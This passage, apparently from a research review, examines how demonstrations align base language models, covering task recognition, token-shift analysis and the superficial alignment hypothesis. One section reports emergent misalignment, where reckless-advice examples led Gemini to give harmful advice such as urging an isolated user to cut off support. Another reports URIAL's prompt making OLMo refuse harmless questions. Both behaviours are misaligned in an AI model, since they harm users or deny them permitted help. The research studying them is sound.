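Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment with URIAL. Researchers could keep the tone, layout and subject of its example answers but make the facts wrong, for example by claiming that solar panels work by burning sunlight, and then measure a base model's accuracy on new questions. A few such errors might reduce accuracy only slightly, because a false claim about solar panels gives the model nothing to copy into an answer about candle wax. But if the model picks up a general pattern of confident, false answers,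 it could get questions on other subjects wrong too.

### Harmful examples and unrelated questions

After seeing bad advice on one subject, some tuned models begin to give harmful answers on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in a prompt could cause it too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated which features of the prompt are responsible.

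Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tuned model from Google, eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. They presented the advice as an assistant's example answers or as documents to consult, then asked 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. Fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned when the advice was presented as documents. When it was presented as example answers, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 percentage points higher for sports. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off their social support.

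Presenting false beliefs as example answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 16.4 points, a smaller increase than with dangerous advice. This is some evidence that false answers on one subject can lead to false answers on others, but the judge scored replies for misalignment, not factual accuracy.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues also found it in xAI's Grok 4.1, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Smaller tuned models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. The effect also depended on the examples' role in the prompt. The same questions and answers had no effect on Gemini when a label described them as negative examples.

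All of these models were tuned, so the results don't show what a base model would do. A base model has no safety training to help it resist a harmful pattern, and in-context alignment presents every demonstration as behaviour to continue, the condition that caused trouble in Gemini. Small base models are sensitive to the content of example answers, since Llama-2-7B became much less safe without URIAL's explicit refusal in the prompt.

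## Do the examples teach the model something or tell it which task it faces?

Demonstrations could improve a base model's answers in two ways. The model might learn from them how an assistant replies. Or it might have already learned this in pre-training, from advice columns, help forums and chat transcripts, and use the demonstrations only as a cue that such a reply should come next. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task learning and task recognition, and designed an experiment to measure them separately.

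### Separating recognition from learning

In task recognition, the model works out what the task is from the kinds of texts and labels in the prompt, then does it as it learned to in pre-training. Film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis. It makes no difference which label goes with which review:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

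Here $x$ is the new text, $y$ is its label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the texts and labels in the demonstrations. The right-hand side has the same texts and labels as the left, but without the pairing. In task learning, the model learns a new rule from the pairs, so the pairing is essential.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of labels:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Possible label for "A wonderful film" | Ability it measures |
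|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Both |
| Random | negative | Recognition |
| Abstract | 1 | Learning |

When they used abstract labels, they also removed any wording that revealed the task. They varied which number stood for which class across prompts, because models tend to associate "0" with negative texts.

The experiments tested three families of base models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy was about the same for all model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model by 5. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large ones improved with more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract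 labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but less.

Results for detecting hateful tweets, in percent correct, illustrate the pattern:

| GPT-3 model and number of demonstrations | Random labels | Abstract labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 8 | 52 | 51 | 54 |
| 350 million parameters, 32 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| 175 billion parameters, 8 | 56 | 55 | 59 |
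| 175 billion parameters, 32 | 57 | 64 | 66 |

The small model's scores hardly changed, and with only 150 test tweets, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The large model gained 9 points with abstract labels and 1 point with random labels.

The flat scores with random labels don't prove that recognition stops improving, because a large model that learns from its demonstrations will also learn from wrong labels, which could hide an improvement. Pan and colleagues note that a model that copes with abstract labels may be linking "1" back to the idea of a positive review, which would be an advanced form of recognition rather than learning. All their tests had one-token answers.

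### Flipped labels

Random labels contain no consistent rule for a model to learn. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a consistent rule that contradicts what models know, by labelling every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that only recognises the task should keep its usual accuracy, while one that learns the flipped rule should fall well below 50%.

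With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. Tuning had made the models rely more on the labels' usual meanings. It also improved learning when the labels were "foo" and "bar", where the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points.

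This suggests examples may redirect a base model more easily than a tuned one. But text-davinci-002 was also tuned, so not every kind of tuning prevents a model from following flipped labels.

Recent small models still have trouble with this test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the demonstrations had correct labels and 47.4% when the labels were flipped. It neither kept the labels' usual meanings nor adopted the new ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations refine what a model already knows and can't redefine its labels.

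That conclusion may be too strong, because eight demonstrations are few compared with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used for two classes. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on some tasks. Whether a small model can learn a new rule therefore seems to depend on the task and the number of demonstrations as well as on its size.

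Recognizing the task can also do more than "refine" a model's answers. When Krishna Kumar asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether two questions meant the same thing, correct demonstrations raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and only 34.9% of its answers stayed the same. The model was probably already able to compare the questions but had been using the labels incorrectly.

### Do the two abilities compete?

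In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities in copies of each model saved at different stages of pre-training. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning. They counted the abilities as competing whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than a small threshold.

The two scores moved in opposite directions in 37.5% of the intervals between copies for OLMo-7B, one of the base models used to test URIAL, and in 56.25% for the smaller MiniCPM-2B. These rates are weak evidence of competition, because two scores that moved randomly and independently would move in opposite directions about half the time.

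Wang and colleagues also found that models with more intense competition tended to do worse with ordinary demonstrations at the end of pre-training (correlation −0.591). They tested at most 11 models, and two did not fit the trend. In the Pythia family, where the models differ mainly in size, larger models generally had less competition.

They then combined two copies of Pythia-1B, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning. Average accuracy rose from 44.55% to 56.25%, while Pythia-12B, which is twelve times larger, scored 51.74%. But combining two randomly chosen copies gave 52.66%, so most of the gain came from averaging predictions made with two kinds of prompt rather than from finding the stage of training at which each ability was best.

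### Recognition as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical account of recognition. A document usually has some hidden property throughout, such as being a biography, and a model that predicts text well has to infer this property from the beginning of the document. Xie and colleagues propose that the model likewise infers a hidden property from a prompt.

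One of their examples is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. A real biography would go from a person's nationality to their occupation, not to another person, so the prompt is an unusual document. But its lines have enough in common for the model to infer what should follow a name.

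The probability of an answer is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\, P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $c$ is a possible task or kind of document. (Xie and colleagues write the sum as an integral.) If a base model is given a question about candle wax, $c$ might be a list of questions, a forum thread or a transcript of a helpful assistant, and each would make a different continuation likely.

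Suppose that, before reading any demonstrations, the model gives the assistant transcript a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each demonstration is 20 times as likely to appear in such a transcript as in any other document. Each one then multiplies the odds by 20:

| Demonstrations | Odds of an assistant transcript | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
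| 2 | 400 to 19 | 95% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 19 | 99.8% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few examples might be enough. After the third example, a fourth can raise the probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. A task that starts with a very low probability can also become the most probable one, as long as its starting probability isn't zero.

Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples, a model's predictions become as good as possible, if the examples distinguish the right task clearly enough to make up for the prompt being unlike the pre-training text. Longer examples reduce errors because each one contains more evidence about the task. The proof assumes that the model predicts its pre-training text perfectly, that this text comes from a simple statistical process and that it included the right task. Their experiments used small models and artificial text.

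Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model read up to 128 examples in which an assistant with a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one, answered yes or no to statements about itself. As the number of examples grew, the model's own answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A Bayesian formula predicted the probabilities of these answers with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it.

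Evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, presumably because later examples partly repeat earlier ones, so the formula needed a correction. The same correction applies to the invented case above. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, the probability of an assistant transcript would be 78% after two examples, 90% after three and over 99% after ten. That is closer to the gradual improvement of Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, which continued until about ten examples.

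### Predictions for an assistant prompt

The two explanations lead to different expectations about in-context alignment. The table compares these expectations with results from experiments in which LLM judges scored base models' open-ended answers.

| Change to the prompt | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding more examples | Scores soon level off | Scores keep rising while new examples add information | Scores levelled off early |
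| Removing the questions | Little harm | Serious harm | Little harm with three examples, more with six |
| Mismatching questions and answers | Little harm | Serious harm | Usually serious harm |
| Searching for the best examples | Little gain | Larger gain | A gain on MT-Bench, little on AlpacaEval |

Recognition explains the first two results well. It also explains why URIAL's format markers and system prompt added almost nothing to Llama-2-7B's average score once demonstrations were present. If every part of the prompt is evidence for the same task, another part will add little once that task is nearly certain.

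But early levelling-off does not rule out learning. A model could learn from a single example to open with a greeting and continue with a numbered list, and then have little more to learn from the next nine. Similarly, the success of answers without questions shows that the model doesn't need the pairs, but it could still be copying tone and layout from the answers. Pan and colleagues define task learning as learning a rule that connects inputs and outputs, so this kind of imitation falls outside both categories.

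The results with mismatched answers contradict the strict definition of recognition. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, the prompt still had the same questions and answers. Under Pan and colleagues' equation, the change should have made no difference, but both models' scores fell.

The Bayesian account can explain this drop, because a prompt in which no answer fits its question is evidence of a document in which unrelated text follows each question. More examples should then make the drop larger, which happened with Llama but not with Mistral.

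The gain from searching for better examples is also hard to explain if "assistant" is a single task that three examples already identify. But most of that gain disappeared on AlpacaEval, so it is only modest evidence that the model learns from the examples. Random SkillMix examples consistently did better than Evol-Instruct ones, which is stronger evidence against the single-task view because both collections clearly show an assistant answering.

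Recognition could still explain the SkillMix results if the model distinguishes many kinds of assistant, some more thorough than others, and the SkillMix examples point to a better one. This is plausible, since pre-training text contains both good and bad advice. But researchers could explain any result by adding another kind of assistant, so to test this explanation they would have to say in advance which kinds the model distinguishes and how strongly each example points to each kind.

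### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers have looked for recognition and learning in a model's internal calculations. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, converted these states into rankings of words. When a prompt paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, the word "capital" ranked first at layer 17, although it did not appear in the prompt. When they replaced the cities with "bar" and "foo", "capital" ranked far from the top.

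They used this ranking to sort classification tasks by whether models recognised them. On recognised tasks, models did much better with a single example than with a written instruction, and more examples added little. On unrecognised tasks, models tended to copy the label of the most similar example, or of the first example if none was similar. Similar examples may therefore matter most when a model can't tell what the task is, which is unlikely with an ordinary request for advice. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* extends the analysis to translation, but not to conversation.

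Researchers can also extract a short internal summary of the demonstrations, called a task vector or function vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how researchers take this vector from the hidden states of a model that has read several examples, then add it to the hidden states while the model processes a new query without examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector must have contained enough information to identify the task.

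Task vectors fit the idea that the model recognises a task from the examples, because a compact signal can apparently stand in for a whole set of them. But they do not prove that the model knew the task beforehand. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes two ways a model can infer a task. It can retrieve one from training or generalise to a new one. The paper also reports that the usual methods of finding task vectors fail when a task has no compact summary.

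*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, which are small components that gather information from earlier tokens. What the paper calls recognition heads made all the possible labels more likely, and they mostly attended to the labels in the demonstrations. Its learning heads favoured the correct label over the others and mostly attended to the new query.

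They then switched off the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets:

- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels at all fell from nearly 100% to about 20%.
- Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

The model could thus lose much of its ability to pick the right label and still identify the possible labels. When the letters of the demonstration texts were scrambled, leaving nothing to learn from them, switching off the learning heads did almost no harm. The recognition heads were also much the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied.

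Yang and colleagues next added the output of each kind of head to the hidden states for a query without demonstrations. In classification, the recognition heads brought accuracy close to its level with demonstrations, and the learning heads helped less. When the model had to write a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, the learning heads improved the reviews significantly more than the recognition heads did, according to an LLM judge that rated sentiment and coherence.

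Of the outputs in these internal studies, the film reviews are the most similar to an assistant's answers, so this result is a reason to be cautious about explaining URIAL by recognition alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing has no fixed set of labels to recognise. However, their recognition heads detect a set of labels, which is much narrower than recognising a helpful assistant. The prompt also specified both the task and the sentiment of the review, so the model had little left to recognise.

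*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) suggests another role for examples in base models. The researchers arranged the names of fruits on a grid, showed the model a walk from one fruit to the next, and asked it to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle of this kind, with the fruits in different places.

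More demonstrations improved the accuracy of Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though the gains gradually levelled off. The researchers could reconstruct the grid from the models' hidden states equally well with or without demonstrations, but erasing it from those states hurt performance more when there were demonstrations. The models evidently inferred the grid from the walk alone, and the demonstrations led them to use it.

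Neither recognition nor learning describes this very well. The arrangement of fruits was new, so the model could not have recalled it from pre-training, and no demonstration contained it. Something similar may happen when a base model with URIAL explains how to remove candle wax. The model may already have the information, and the examples may make it more likely to reach the answer. This remains a guess, though, because Matsutani and colleagues' main test had one-word answers.

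### A test with open-ended answers

To create an equivalent of abstract labels in an assistant prompt, researchers could invent a rule that is unlikely to appear in pre-training text. For example, the rule could be to answer questions about food with a numbered list and questions about machines with a rhyming couplet. Researchers would give a base model several examples that follow the rule, then ask new questions about both subjects and check the form of each answer.

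We would not expect a model that only recognises an assistant transcript to follow the rule. A model that only copies the style of the answers might use both forms, but would not match them to the right subjects. To do that, it would have to learn from the pairs. Running the test with different numbers of examples and different sizes of base model would show whether this ability grows with both, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments with one-token answers.

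## At which words do base and tuned models differ?

Before designing URIAL, Lin and colleagues examined what tuning changes by giving a base model and its tuned version the same unfinished answer and comparing the next token each predicted. The predictions matched for most tokens. Many of the differences were in greetings, list openers and cautions, which Lin and colleagues then wrote into their demonstrations.

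### Ranking the tuned model's words

The tuned model first answers a query with greedy decoding. The base model then receives the query and the beginning of that answer, and ranks every token that could come next. Its rank for the token the tuned model chose is called the base rank:

$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $o_t$ is the tuned model's token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and # counts the tokens $v$ to which the base model gives a higher probability than $o_t$. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

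Suppose the tuned model answers the question about candle wax with "Sure! Let the wax harden first." The ranks below are invented:

| Answer so far | Tuned model's next token | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sure | 60 | Shifted |
| Sure | ! | 1 | Unshifted |
| Sure! | Let | 3 | Marginal |
| Sure! Let | the | 1 | Unshifted |
| Sure! Let the | wax | 1 | Unshifted |
| Sure! Let the wax | harden | 2 | Marginal |
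| Sure! Let the wax harden | first | 1 | Unshifted |
| Sure! Let the wax harden first | . | 1 | Unshifted |

The base model would hardly ever open with "Sure", but once that word is in place, it continues much as the tuned model did.

The base and tuned models can rank a word differently and still give the same answer. When asked who created Superman, the chat version of Llama 2 described the creators as "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model put "writers" first, at 58%, and "artists" third, at 13%. The position counts as marginal, but the base model might just have named the two professions in the other order.

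### How often the models disagree

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the base model's top choice (unshifted) and 14.5% were its second or third choice (marginal), so 92.2% were among its top three. The other 7.8% were shifted.

They also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across all three pairs, they give the share of shifted tokens as 5–7% in one place and 5–8% in another. The second range fits the Llama figure better.

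In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. The base model could evidently supply these facts once the answer had begun.

The differences also shrank as answers went on. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank fell below 5, and towards the end the base model gave the tuned model's tokens probabilities close to 1. However, only long answers contribute to the averages at late positions. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies the same ranking to reasoning models, warns that absolute positions can mislead when lengths vary.

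### From shifted words to example answers

Lin and colleagues put words of the kind that often shifted into URIAL's demonstrations:

| Purpose | Tokens that often shifted | Wording in URIAL's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and courtesy | "Hello", "Thank", "Please" | Every answer opens with "Hi!" or "Hello!" |
| Opening a list | "Here", "including", "1" | "below are some of the most common types", followed by numbered items |
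| Caution or refusal | "However", "cannot", "sorry" | "However, I cannot assist with that request." |
| Final reminder | The first part of "Remember" | Two of the three answers close with a warning that starts with "Remember" |

The demonstrations are meant to make these words more likely at the few points where the base model would otherwise choose different ones, on the assumption that it can produce the rest without help. Lin and colleagues report that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for an untuned model to continue fluently with the answer.

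This is a sensible way to choose phrases, but nobody seems to have tested them by adding or removing only these words in a set of demonstrations. Hua and colleagues' experiments changed the tone, length or structure of whole answers.

### Why a small share of tokens can matter

At a rate of 22.3%, the base model's first choice differs from the tuned model's at about 45 places in a 200-token answer, and about 16 of these are shifted. At every place where they differ, the comparison continues with the tuned model's choice instead of the base model's.

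If the base model generated text on its own, it would soon write a different answer from the tuned model's. If it had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, independently of the others, it would match the tuned model's first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the models differ most at the start.

One early word can decide the whole reply. Suppose a user asks how to hurt someone, and both models begin with "I". The tuned model continues with "cannot", while the base model would have continued with "would". After "I cannot", both models will probably predict "help with that". "Cannot" is then the only shifted token, but without it the user might have received instructions instead of a refusal.

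The same problem affects the finding that differences shrink as the answer goes on. By the hundredth token, the base model's context contains 99 tokens of the tuned model's writing, which act much like a demonstration. Its agreement at that point suggests that a base model can continue in an assistant's style after a good start, which is encouraging for in-context alignment, but it doesn't mean that the base model would have produced the same answer alone.

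Several other details affect how much the percentages can prove:

- **Easy tokens.** Names such as "Siegel" take up two tokens, and almost any competent model will predict "gel" after "Jerry Sie". Such positions raise the agreement between any two models.
- **Frequent words.** "However" can appear in answers on every subject, while "Chihuahua" appears in few. A list of the most frequently shifted tokens will therefore favour words of style, even if tuning also changed many different facts.
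- **Different prompts.** Llama-2-chat received its official system prompt, with instructions about safety and honesty, while the base model received a plain template. Some shifted cautions may come from that prompt instead of from tuning.

Ranks also don't reflect changes in confidence. If tuning raises the probability of a first-choice token from 30% to 95%, the position still counts as unshifted, although a base model that samples its tokens would usually write something else there. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures such changes with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step. Tuning typically cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by as much as a factor of 10 at the beginning of an answer (from 12 to 1.2). Giving a base model a short opening in a tuned model's style also quickly reduced its branching factor.

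Training meant to add knowledge can also shift only a small share of tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same three classes to continual pre-training, in which a model reads more text, usually to learn about a subject. With ordinary training of the full model, only 4.37% of tokens shifted in one comparison and 5.61% in another. These shares are close to those for chat tuning, so we can't tell from the number of shifted tokens whether a model learned style or facts.

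### Inserting the missing words

A stronger test is to change a few of a base model's words and see how this affects the rest of the answer. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, first repeated the ranking on Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B, and found that base models usually gave their first choice a low probability at the shifted positions. In one test, when the base Llama-2-70B gave its first choice a probability below 10%, that choice differed from the tuned model's over 90% of the time.

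They then let each base model write until the probability of its first choice fell below a threshold of 30% or 40%. At that point they inserted one word from a much smaller tuned model and let the base model continue. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no demonstrations:

| Base model | Base model alone | Small tuned model alone | Base model with inserted words | Tuned version of the base model |
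|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. Most of the words it inserted were formatting or transitions, while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning. Using a larger model to insert words helped little, but using a larger base model helped a lot.

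Such words can change the content of an answer. For example, Llama-2-70B was asked how many students did not get called back if 43 tried out for a basketball team and 26 got called back. It immediately answered 21. Inserting "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later led it to work through the problem and reach the correct answer, 17, even though the inserted words contained no arithmetic.

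Fei and colleagues also compared this method with URIAL's three demonstrations. On the ordinary queries of just-eval-instruct, URIAL scored slightly higher for Llama and Gemma and slightly lower for OLMo. On the 11 tests it did much worse for all three, averaging 16.2 for OLMo. URIAL's prompt made OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe, and OLMo scored 0 on a puzzle about flipping coins. This is direct evidence that a demonstration like URIAL's might cause unnecessary refusals. A fixed prompt makes "cannot" more likely whatever the query, while a tuned model can suggest the word only when it fits.

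Later words matter too. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports that adjusting a base model's probabilities at the positions where it was most uncertain worked better than adjusting them at the first tokens of the answer. Qwen3 base models with about 20% of their tokens adjusted matched or beat the tuned versions in several settings. A reward model scored the answers automatically, so a preference for style could have affected this result too.

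### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly looked at models trained to reason through mathematics problems. No one seems to have counted Lin and colleagues' three classes for an ordinary chat assistant built on a base model from 2025 or 2026.

Among reasoning models, which words differ depends on the kind of training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, shifted few tokens, mainly logical words such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions shifted many kinds of tokens throughout the answer, including ones irrelevant to the task. On four tests that need little reasoning, the base model averaged 45.7, the reinforcement-trained model 53.2, and the model fine-tuned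 on long solutions 21.1.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how much such rare changes matter. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, with the SimpleRL and DAPO recipes. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and more than 83% with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

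The researchers then swapped tokens between the models while they wrote, but only where their probabilities clearly differed. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Recipe | Tokens swapped | Average number per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into the base model's answer | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
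| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into the trained model's answer | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into the base model's answer | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into the trained model's answer | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

A few per cent of the tokens were therefore enough to create or remove the whole gain in accuracy. Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so most of these decisive tokens would count as marginal or unshifted under Lin and colleagues' definitions. Most of the tokens the base model chose instead looked reasonable to a human reader, but they led to wrong answers.

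Differences between base and tuned models don't always shrink over a long answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a base model fell early and stayed low, as Lin and colleagues had reported. But when they compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to about 30%. These models typically differed at words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the start of a sentence. Within a sentence, disagreement dropped from about 40% to 15% over the first few tokens.

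The gap in size complicates this comparison, but a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout, so size alone can't explain the rise. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

Their result also helps interpret the figure of 77.7%, because it shows that two models can agree on most words and still differ greatly in what they can do. A base model about one twentieth the size of the reasoning model, and without its training, made the same first choice at roughly 70% of positions late in the answer.

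## Do these results show that alignment mostly sets style?

A few demonstrations can get a base model to behave much like an assistant, and base and tuned models agree on most of the words in an answer. One explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a few months before URIAL appeared. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

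The hypothesis combines claims that need different evidence:

- Tuning changes only the style of a model's answers.
- Tuning adds no knowledge or ability.
- It takes little information to draw out what the model learned in pre-training.

There is good evidence that a little information can draw out much of what a base model can already do. Whether tuning also adds knowledge or ability probably depends on the kind of tuning. The claim that tuning changes only style is the hardest to defend, because it also affects what a model refuses to do and how reliably it behaves.

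### Tuning on 1,000 examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on 1,000 pairs of queries and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The queries covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They called the model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

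People then compared answers from LIMA and other models to 300 new queries. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

More examples of the same kind did not seem to help. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, and ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers stayed about the same. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6.

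LIMA could also hold a conversation to some extent, although each of its training examples had only one query and one answer. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so LLaMA had probably learned most of this ability in pre-training.

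These results fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence that tuning adds no knowledge. People can prefer an answer without checking its facts. The 43% against GPT-4 also includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. A large model might also need only a few examples because it learns new things quickly, rather than because it already knew them.

### Reproducing a tuned model's answers

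*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested whether a prompted base model could write what its tuned version would have written. It used two sets of open-ended questions, one from LIMA's data and one on controversial topics.

They measured similarity by the words that two answers share. They removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to stems, so that "harden" and "hardened" count as the same word. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of stems in the two answers, their similarity is

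$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one answer about candle wax contains "wax", "harden", "scrape" and "ice", and another contains "wax", "harden", "scrape", "iron" and "paper". The answers contain six different words in total and share three of them, so their similarity is 0.5.

A tuned model's answers to the same question vary, so Lake and colleagues used the average similarity between them as a target. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this average was 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on the controversial ones. They then drew five answers to each question from the base model and compared them with an answer from the tuned model. The table shows the results for the controversial questions.

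| Prompt for the base model | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| URIAL's queries with the tuned model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Random queries with the tuned model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Similar queries with the tuned model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| URIAL's queries with the tuned model's answers and summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 |

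With summaries in the prompt, the closest base answer reached 0.31 on these questions and 0.33 on the LIMA questions, close to the target of 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that base models can produce answers that resemble a tuned model's answers as closely as those answers resemble each other.

However, the summaries contain much of the content of the tuned model's answers. GPT-4 wrote them from those answers, including the answer to the question that the base model was about to receive. In the demonstration about renewable energy, the summary names all ten energy sources that the tuned model's answer lists. The base model therefore only had to expand on content from the tuned model's answer. Without summaries, similarity on the controversial questions never rose above 0.27.

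The comparison also favours the base model because it uses the closest of that model's five answers but an average for the target. With averages for both, the figures are 0.25 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned one. The experiment shows that a base model can write such answers with help, but not that it would produce the same content on its own.

On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. This changes what a reader learns, so it is more than a change of tone or layout.

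Another finding by Lake and colleagues supports the hypothesis better. When a base model's answer contained information that the tuned model's answer lacked, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. The tuned model also tended to give one long answer combining information that the base model had spread over several. On these questions, tuning seems to have selected and combined useful material without removing much of it. Lake and colleagues caution that they tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, on English question answering.

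### Tuning without instructions

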